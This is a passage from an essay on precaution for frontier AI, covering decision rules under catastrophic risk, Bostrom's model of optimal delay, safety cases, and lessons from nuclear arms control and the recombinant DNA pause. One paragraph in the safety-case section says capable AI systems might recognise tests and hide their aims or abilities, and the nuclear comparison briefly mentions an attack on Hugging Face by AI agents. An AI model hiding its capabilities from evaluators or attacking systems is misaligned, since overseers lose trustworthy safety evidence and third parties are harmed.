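In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong version gives no guidance. He called it "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, mentioned earlier, is an example. The trials might have harmed volunteers, but the ban left other people exposed to a deadly infection. A regulator required to prove its policy harmless could therefore neither allow the trials nor ban them.

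The frontier developer's case has the same structure, because nobody can show that any of the options is safe. Training the model might cause a disaster. If the developer delays, patients whom the model would have helped to cure might die, or a less careful rival might go first. Enforcing a worldwide ban might lead to a war.

Supporters of the strong version could avoid the paralysis by applying it only to new activities, but they would then be treating existing dangers as acceptable simply because they are old. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein contrasted the strong version with weaker ones that cover only serious or irreversible damage. The Rio wording largely avoids his objection, but mainly because it requires so little. A more useful rule would forbid some options and still permit others.

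### Maximin, catastrophe and consistency

One such rule uses *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin ignores probabilities, so following it in ordinary life leads to absurd choices. Harsanyi pointed out that someone following it would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane there might crash.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions, most of which he took from Rawls:

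- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, not merely imaginable.

Harsanyi's traveller fails the first condition, since airlines publish accident statistics. The frontier developer's case meets the third condition and arguably the first and the last. The second is the hardest to meet, because a patient with an incurable cancer cares a great deal about the gains. Maximin also ranks a one-year delay that halves the risk no higher than no delay, because the worst outcome would still be extinction.

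Sunstein proposed the Anti-Catastrophe Principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under this rule, regulators who face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign it a probability should try to eliminate the worst outcome. But they should choose cost-effective precautions and avoid risking one catastrophe to prevent another. Unlike Gardiner's rule, Sunstein's lets regulators consider the cost of precautions even when the conditions for maximin hold.

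Daniel Steel addressed the paralysis more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that a precaution should be proportional to the threat, which he divided into two tests. Under the *consistency* test, a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also give a reason to reject it. Under the *efficiency* test, the decision-maker picks the least costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

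Suppose the rule is to prevent any catastrophe with a scientifically plausible mechanism. A military campaign to destroy other countries' data centres could plausibly start a nuclear war, so the rule would forbid both the campaign and the AI it was meant to stop. It would allow a year of compulsory tests unless the delay could plausibly cause a catastrophe. If the rule forbids every option, the decision-maker has to demand stronger evidence before applying it. Steel's tests thus turn Sunstein's objection into a way to adjust the rule, although people will still disagree about which mechanisms are plausible.

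### The argument from ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) keeps the demand for proof of safety but restricts it to risks of *ruin*, meaning irreversible harm on a very large scale, such as human extinction. It requires scientific near-certainty that a step is safe in such cases, and leaves local and recoverable harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

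They argue that a harm that lasts forever is infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh the risk. They add that small risks of ruin accumulate, because anyone who accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 once has the same reason to accept it again. After 1,000 such risks the chance of ruin is about 10%, after 10,000 it is 63%, and after 50,000 it is above 99%.

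Taleb and colleagues would weigh the risks of nuclear energy against its benefits. A reactor accident can do great damage, but engineers have studied the risk extensively, and the harm from a small number of reactors remains fairly local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because these can breed with wild plants and are an ingredient of much processed food. They hold that scientists can recognise a systemic risk without knowing how the harm would happen. This claim is the least convincing part of their argument, since a gene could spread to every maize field in the world without being able to destroy agriculture.

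Treating human extinction as an infinite loss also brings the paralysis back. An engineered virus might end humanity, and advanced AI might help to stop it. Refusing to build the AI would then carry an infinite expected loss, just as building it would, and nobody can rank two infinite losses. Taleb and colleagues treat many natural risks as practically zero because life has survived them for 3 billion years, but life has no such record of surviving engineered viruses.

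Small risks do not always add up to a large one. If one step carries a 1% risk and each later step carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2% however many steps follow. The argument from accumulating risk is therefore strongest against a developer who keeps taking similar risks, and weaker if each step makes the next one safer.

Taleb and colleagues make the more robust argument that when ruin is possible, greater uncertainty usually makes it more likely. This weakens a common objection to precaution, that nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose a scientist's best estimate is three units below the level at which a system collapses. If the estimate has a standard deviation of one unit, the chance of collapse is about 0.13%. If the standard deviation is two units, the chance is 6.7%, about fifty times higher. Someone who distrusts the scientist's model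 should therefore be more worried than someone who trusts it.

The table applies the rules to the frontier developer's three main options.

| Rule | Train now | Train after a year of tests | Ban training worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardiner's, if its conditions hold | No | No | Yes, if the ban's worst outcome is less bad |
| Sunstein's | Probably not | Yes, if the tests are worth their cost | Only if enforcement risks no other catastrophe |
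| Steel's | No | Yes, if delay has no plausible route to catastrophe | Only if it is consistent and nothing cheaper works |
| Taleb and colleagues' | No | Only if the tests make safety nearly certain | Yes, until safety is nearly certain |

None of the rules supports training now. They differ on whether a test that lowers the risk without removing it is enough, and on how much the dangers of a ban matter.

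### The value of waiting

How much a delay is worth depends partly on how fast the danger is falling. Suppose a step brings a benefit B if it goes well and a loss L if it causes a disaster. If the chance of disaster now is p₀, the expected value of acting now is:

(1 − p₀)B − p₀L = B − p₀(B + L)

If waiting lowers the chance to p₁ but costs c, the expected value of acting later is B − p₁(B + L) − c. Waiting is therefore better than acting now if:

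(p₀ − p₁)(B + L) > c

Let B = 1, L = 10, c = 0.1 and p₀ = 10%. If waiting lowers the risk to 8%, the left side is 0.02 × 11 = 0.22, which is more than 0.1, so waiting is better. If waiting lowers the risk only to 9.5%, the left side is 0.055, so waiting is worse. Waiting breaks even when p₁ is about 9.1%.

The formula omits the option of never acting, which has a value of zero. The table includes it.

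| Risk after waiting | Act now | Wait, then act | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −0.10 | +0.02 | 0 |
| 8.5% | −0.10 | −0.035 | 0 |
| 9.5% | −0.10 | −0.145 | 0 |

With these figures, acting now is worse than never acting, whatever happens to the risk later. At 8.5%, waiting is better than acting now, but the step is still not worth taking afterwards. So a developer who shows that delay would not help has not shown that it should go ahead.

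Waiting can also help if it reveals how dangerous a step is without making it safer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the step is completely safe and a 20% chance that it carries a 50% risk of disaster. The overall risk is still 10%, so acting now is still worth −0.1. If a year's research shows whether the step is safe, the decision-maker can go ahead only if it is. Waiting reduces the value by 0.1 either way, so the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7.

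Economists call this gain *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for the development of wild land. People who leave a valley alone can still dam it later, but they cannot restore it once they have dammed it. The gain is small for reversible steps, because people can learn by trying them and then stop. It disappears if the decision-maker would go ahead whatever the research found, or if a rival takes the step in the meantime.

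### Bostrom on the cost of delay

The futurist Max More proposed a *proactionary principle* in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It protects the freedom to innovate, counts lost opportunities as a harm of restrictions, and places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. More was right that a delay can kill people, just as an accident can. But his principle works badly for irreversible steps, where precaution matters most, because opponents may be unable to prove that such a step is dangerous before it happens.

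Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is the fullest attempt to calculate what people would lose by delaying superintelligence. His simplest model, described in the previous section, compares launching it immediately with never launching it. He then asks how long people should wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk.

He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, their death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. The table shows the delay that maximises average life expectancy.

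| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing, and launching immediately is best even if the risk is 95%. If progress is very fast, a short wait removes most of the risk. The longest delays are best when the initial risk is high and falls slowly.

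Other assumptions change the results moderately. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If extra years are worth less to people who already expect a long life, the best delay is 1.1 years.

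In a more elaborate version, Bostrom supposes that researchers learn fastest once they have a working system to study. The best time to pause is then after the system exists but before its full release, a policy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

He also lets researchers run safety tests and use the results to decide when to launch. The tests are useful only if decision-makers respond to them. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because a system that keeps passing its tests can launch sooner, but the average risk rises slightly.

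The calculation assumes that somebody can choose the launch date, but nobody can. Bostrom lists many ways in which a real pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It might move the work to less careful countries or to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, a sudden and more dangerous jump could follow. He most favours a pause in which a leading developer uses part of its lead to work on safety, since such a pause ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay is roughly this kind of pause.

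Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarized Bostrom's message in the newsletter *Import AI 445* as "we should go for it". But Bostrom wrote that the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

### How the answer changes with the death rate and with future generations

Bostrom overstates how many people would die during a short delay because he assumes that everyone has the same constant chance of dying. If people have 40 years left on average, that implies 2.5% of them die each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The rate is lower because most people are young and will not die soon.

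To see why this matters, let h be the share of people who die each year, p the current risk from superintelligence and k the rate at which that risk falls. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the lower risk saves more people than ordinary causes kill in the meantime, which is roughly when:

kp > h(1 − p)

When h is smaller, p has to fall further before launching is the best choice. At a death rate of 1% a year, still above the present rate, the best delay in the earlier example rises from eight months to 8.6 years.

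The same condition can be adapted for someone who cares above all about future generations. Their main concern is human survival, so h becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, causes extinction. That chance is far smaller than a person's yearly chance of dying. The table assumes that the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, and that a successful launch removes the other dangers. The extinction rates are invented.

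| Who counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Launch once the risk is | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of people die | 18.6% | 8 months |
| People now alive, lower death rate | 1% of people die | 8.1% | 8.6 years |
| Future generations, more dangerous world | 0.1% chance of extinction | 0.94% | 29 years |
| Future generations, safer world | 0.01% chance of extinction | 0.09% | 51 years |

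Counting future generations thus lengthens the delay from months to decades. Bostrom left this calculation for later work, though he acknowledged in a footnote that very long delays can be best from this point of view if they lower existential risk. Häggström was angry about the omission because he cares about future generations. He also complained that Bostrom ignored consent.

Waiting is not always better for future generations. If safety research stalled, each year of delay would add danger from other causes without reducing the risk from AI, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) balances similar dangers and finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. Under the condition above, an extinction rate of 0.3% a year from other causes would justify launching at a risk of about 2.8%. Binder also found it worrying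 that it is rational for selfish actors to accept larger risks than humanity as a whole would. A developer whose leaders want to live to see a cure for ageing might therefore launch too early even if they judged the danger correctly.

### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about the probability. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, which would bind states even without a treaty on AI. They combine this with the human right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

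They find that existing rules do not meet this duty. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" and includes a requirement for switching systems off safely, but it does not directly address extinction. Neither does the Council of Europe's convention, the first binding international treaty on AI.

The argument's weakest point is the legal status of the precautionary principle, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact content remains disputed. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body declined to decide whether precaution was a general rule of international law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it one, which gives the argument some support but does not establish a settled rule.

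Even if the duty exists, it most likely rests on the Rio wording, which does not specify how much a state must do. A government could claim to comply by requiring modest safety tests. The duty would also bind states, not companies, and few courts could enforce it against a powerful state. Its main practical use may be political, because a government could no longer defend inaction by saying that the experts disagree.

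### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A more concrete way to shift the burden of proof is to require a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. The operator must write the case, and the installation may not operate until the regulator accepts it.

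A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. A developer might claim, for example, that a model used through its website will not help a novice make a biological weapon. To support this, the developer could show that the website's filters block dangerous requests and that thieves are unlikely to obtain an unfiltered copy. The evidence might include experts' attempts to defeat the filters and an audit of the company's security. If the company later published the model's weights, the case would no longer apply, because anyone could run the model without the filters.

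Compulsory tests, which Amodei has proposed, put more of the burden on the testers than a safety-case rule would. The developer can go ahead with a model unless a test finds something wrong, even if the model poses a danger that nobody thought to test for. Under a safety-case rule, the developer would have to explain why the tests cover the important dangers.

Who has the burden of proof can make a large difference. In a hypothetical example, developers propose 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. If regulators must prove danger, they catch 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly block 5% of the safe ones. If developers must prove safety, they succeed for 80% of the safe models and mistakenly for 5% of the dangerous ones.

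| Who has the burden of proof | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators must prove danger | 30 | 45 |
| Developers must prove safety | 5 | 180 |

Moving the burden of proof to developers stops 25 more dangerous models but also blocks 135 more safe ones, so it is worthwhile if approving a dangerous model is more than 5.4 times as bad as blocking a safe one. A model that might cause a worldwide disaster easily meets that condition, and a developer whose safe model is blocked can return with better evidence. An AI system that recommends films would probably not meet it.

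Safety cases can also give false reassurance, since their writers usually want approval. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe.

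Safety evidence may be harder to trust for AI than for aircraft, because an AI system, unlike a wing, might behave differently when it is being tested. Häggström pointed to growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that present AI systems are beginning to be aware of their own situation, and warned that a more capable system might hide its aims or abilities. A safety case for a system that might recognise a test would therefore also need other evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings or proof that outside controls would contain it even if it misbehaved.

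## Norms from nuclear weapons

The rules of precaution in the previous section depend on someone being able to make people hold back. Nuclear technology has the longest record of attempts to do this, beginning six years before the first bomb.

### Keeping fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. In New York in January 1939, he learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, these could split further nuclei, and the process might cause an enormous explosion. Szilard wanted physicists in Britain, France and the United States to keep such results from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

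Szilard and Fermi both thought they were being cautious. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he took caution to mean assuming that a chain reaction would happen and preparing for it, while Fermi took it to mean playing down an unlikely possibility.

In mid-March the Columbia physicists found that fission does release neutrons, about two per split. Fermi believed that science depended on open publication, but after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, he asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. His deference to the majority fits what was later named the principle of conformity.

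Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record who made each discovery first but delay printing. Laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading physicists in Britain promised support, and a rival American group agreed to withhold future results. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through the editor of the *Physical Review*, so he could spot anyone who had not heard of the plan.

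Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to such an unprecedented pact, promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. If others published first, his group might lose the credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. An American news agency had wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had already made his discovery. In April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The paper helped prompt official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

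The case resembles the unilateralist's curse, since one group's decision undid the restraint of the rest. But Joliot also had private reasons to publish, and he was right that the bomb people then imagined, made from tons of natural uranium, was a remote prospect. Szilard also organised the effort poorly. He had promised to cable Joliot if the Americans agreed on secrecy, but no cable came before the French group published its first result. Such a pact is fragile even when well organised. If ten laboratories each had an independent 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that all ten would do so is only 35%.

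A second attempt succeeded in 1940, after the war had begun. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which decided what to withhold. The government took no part. Even before Breit's committee started work, Szilard and his colleagues had held back two important results. One was a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton, who predicted that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. The other was Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it.

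Weart says only that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Germany had other reasons for not building a bomb. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

### Appeals to the government

By 1945 the decision had passed from the physicists to the government. CERN Courier describes how scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and the Nobel laureate James Franck, warned that the United States could not keep the underlying ideas secret. In June, Franck and six colleagues sent the Secretary of War a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of many countries. They argued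 that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement and start an arms race.

The government's scientific advisers, Fermi among them, replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went through Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, who was slow to pass it on. Truman was already in Germany for the Potsdam conference and probably never saw it.

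It might not have changed his mind. The Allies published surrender terms on 26 July without mentioning the bomb, and Japan did not accept them. The scientists were also divided. In a July poll of 150 of them in Chicago, the largest group, 46%, favoured a military demonstration in Japan before full use, and only 2% wanted to keep the bomb out of the war altogether.

Teller refused to sign for a different reason. In his reply to Szilard (*Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*), he wrote that the "accident" of having built the bomb gave scientists no special say in its use. He thought that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, who first needed the facts. This is a good argument against letting experts decide for everyone, but because the bomb was secret, the people could not decide either, and the decision was in practice left to a few officials.

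### The Baruch Plan

After the Second World War, the American government considered giving up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied how that effort failed and what the failure suggests for AI.

In March 1946 a group of consultants, with Oppenheimer as its leading physicist, wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone would fail because the same mines and plants serve both power stations and bombs. They therefore proposed a new UN authority that would own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant, leaving the safe plants to individual countries. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed.

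The authority would supply countries with reactor fuel that it had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope (a variant of the same element) to make it useless for weapons. Scientists later found that this does not work as the consultants had believed. An authority that relied on denaturing might have supplied bomb material to the countries it was supposed to restrain.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN. Baruch proposed leaving most mining and refining to private companies, ending the Security Council's veto on atomic matters, and imposing "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" on violators. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days after Baruch's presentation, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that all countries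 destroy their bombs within three months, that the veto remain, and that each country punish its own violators.

The Soviet objections had substance, although both sides used the talks for propaganda. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, the secrecy of its progress and of its uranium reserves, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before he decided whether to continue. Inspections might also have shown American bombers where to strike. But any system weak enough to reassure Stalin would have left Washington unsure whether he was secretly building a bomb. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it.

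American officials were also too confident. In 1944 the senior science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant said that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves, who had the best access to secret information, usually said twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in the world in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

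Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, because the two governments' interests were too far apart. They draw several lessons for powerful technologies in general:

- Radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough, but support for them may be shallow. Baruch preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions.
- Secrecy gives power to whoever controls the information. Groves won arguments because his critics did not know what he knew.
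- Officials who are about to leave office may be readier to take risks for cooperation, as Henry Stimson was shortly before he retired as Secretary of War.

This is a single case, known mostly from American records. The lesson about secrecy applies most directly to AI, because companies know far more about their unreleased models than regulators or the public do.

### Treaties

Governments then gave up on a world monopoly and tried narrower limits, four of which the table compares.

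| Measure | Who accepted limits | How others checked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Each country's own instruments | None of the three tested for nearly three years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The same three, then most other countries | Air sampling, seismometers, satellites | Their tests moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Mainly countries without nuclear weapons | International inspectors | Nine countries have the bomb today |
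| New START, 2010 | United States and Russia | Inspections and exchanges of data | Expired in February 2026 |

The testing moratorium was a set of matching promises, not a treaty, so any party could end it at will. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the following month it exploded a device of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. It could not have prepared such a series overnight, so the moratorium had not stopped preparations, and the country that prepared best gained from breaking it.

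The 1963 treaty banned only the kinds of nuclear tests that countries could detect from outside. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive dust that aircraft can collect, but instruments of the time could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, so the treaty permitted underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had alarmed the public since the Castle Bravo test, but it did not stop the arms race. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, and in 2026 the United States accused China of testing secretly.

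The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the material present, and use seals and cameras between visits. They treat about 8 kilograms of missing plutonium as enough for a bomb.

The agency's work expanded under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which rests on a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civil nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept theirs and promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

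In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, so today's total of nine is a success. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves only part of the credit, because bombs are expensive and many countries rely on American protection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 before testing a bomb. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s because they checked only the sites Iraq had declared. Governments later agreed on wider powers for the International Atomic Energy Agency, but each country has to accept them separately.

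The countries with the most nuclear weapons have restrained themselves mainly through agreements with each other. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though both sides said they were still observing the limits (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). When the treaty expired in February 2026, the two countries had no binding limit on their arsenals for the first time in more than half a century.

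President Trump wants any successor treaty to include China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020. China has resisted because the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each. In November 2026 the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That pledge helped prepare the way for treaties in 1987 and 1991 that cut both arsenals, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, so the new statement may still lead to agreements.

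### Licences and safety goals for reactors

Governments have found it easier to restrain power companies than to restrain one another. An American company must obtain a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it operates a reactor, so the company bears the burden of proving that the reactor is safe. The NRC examines the company's detailed safety analysis and can later order the reactor to shut down.

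In 1986, seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the NRC also published numerical goals. For people living near a reactor, the risk of being killed promptly by an accident there should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Americans' risk from other accidents was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal is about 5 in 10 million a year. The risk of fatal cancer from the reactor should likewise stay below 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, or about 2 in a million a year. These goals guide the regulator, and operators do not have to prove that each reactor meets them.

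Engineers estimate the risk of a severe reactor accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. The results can be too optimistic. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guideline of one severe core accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Worldwide, at least five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 years of operation, or about one every 4,000 years. The comparison is rough because most of these reactors were outside the United States.

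Rules like these can loosen when a government wants more of the technology. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation do some harm. The order did not replace the 1986 goals.

The goals would be very strict if applied to AI, but still not strict enough. Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk, about 1% a year, is 20,000 times the goal for prompt deaths. Yet if an AI system met that goal exactly, with a 5 in 10 million chance each year of killing everyone, the expected toll would still be 4,000 deaths a year. The NRC wrote its goals for accidents that kill people near a reactor, so they set no separate limit on the risk of killing everyone at once. AI developers also have no data equivalent to valve failure rates, so a regulator could not yet calculate whether a model met such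 a goal.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Nuclear controls work largely because bombs need scarce materials. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments track these chips much as they track enriched uranium.

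The weakness of this idea is that the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fixed by physics, while the computing power needed to train a given model falls as methods improve. If a dangerous model needed 10,000 chips today and the requirement halved every year, it would need about 310 after five years. A limit that once covered a few large data centres would then have to cover thousands of small ones.

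Detecting violations would also be harder. Satellites can find a very large data centre, but a forbidden training run looks from outside like any other heavy computing. An inspector would have to know what the chips were calculating, and a company or government would fear that the inspector might steal its model. The Baruch Plan faced the same conflict between openness and security. It may be worse for AI, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas an inspector who has seen a uranium plant would still have to build one.

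In the 1940s governments owned nearly all nuclear technology, but private companies lead in AI. This makes some regulation easier, since a government can license a handful of companies at home without a treaty, as it licenses reactors. But companies can lobby against the rules, and international agreements bind them only if their governments enforce those agreements. Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI as more public and widely shared than nuclear technology. Leading American companies now keep their best models' weights secret, but open models are only a few months behind.

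The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious before the UN debated them. Fallout later made the danger of testing obvious too. Nothing comparable has happened with AI. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a clear warning to specialists, but nobody died. A catastrophe large enough to persuade everyone might come too late to help.

Civil demand is probably the biggest obstacle. The uranium in most power reactor fuel is 3% to 5% uranium-235, compared with about 90% for weapons, so inspectors have a chance to notice cheating before the fuel is enriched to weapons grade. General AI models have no such margin, because a system that designs medicines may also help to design a pathogen. Demand for nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which more capable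 AI would stop being worth having.

Some people still want an international agency. At the 2026 summit in Delhi, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty closer to the original American plan of 1946. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted the scale of AI training and checked compliance by tracking chips and their use.

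ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, draws the lesson from 1946 in *Cold War to Code War* that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity. It wants agreements that make this easier to accept. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Monitoring the largest data centres would be one such measure. It would miss small training runs but cover those that only a few companies can afford.

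The IAEA is also a misleading model for an AI agency because it mainly inspects countries that do not have nuclear weapons. When it finds a serious violation, it reports to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. An AI agency built the same way would keep newcomers out while leaving American and Chinese developers, who pose most of the present risk, largely to their own governments. Restraining those developers would require something closer to New START between the two countries, and each would have to believe that it could verify the other's compliance.

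## Norms from biology

Norms in biology have depended on scientists who chose to limit their own research and on the governments that fund their work. Biology has no scarce material to control, as nuclear weapons have enriched uranium, because microbes copy themselves and thousands of laboratories own the tools to alter them.

### The recombinant DNA pause

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was working with DNA from SV40, a tumour virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that hybrid DNA containing tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg put the work aside because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,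 1973-1980*.

Berg's restraint did not stop anyone else. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* on a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Other laboratories asked for plasmids, and some were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up, as Time's *Doomsday* reported. Berg said he was "really shocked".

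In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself in a cell. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

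Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the pause. Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret had failed in 1939, and several differences probably explain why the pause succeeded. The letter appeared in a leading journal, so scientists did not have to learn of it by cable. Cohen and Boyer, whose plasmids other laboratories wanted, signed it. The pause covered only a few kinds of experiment, and everyone knew that a meeting would review it within months.

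### Matching containment to risk

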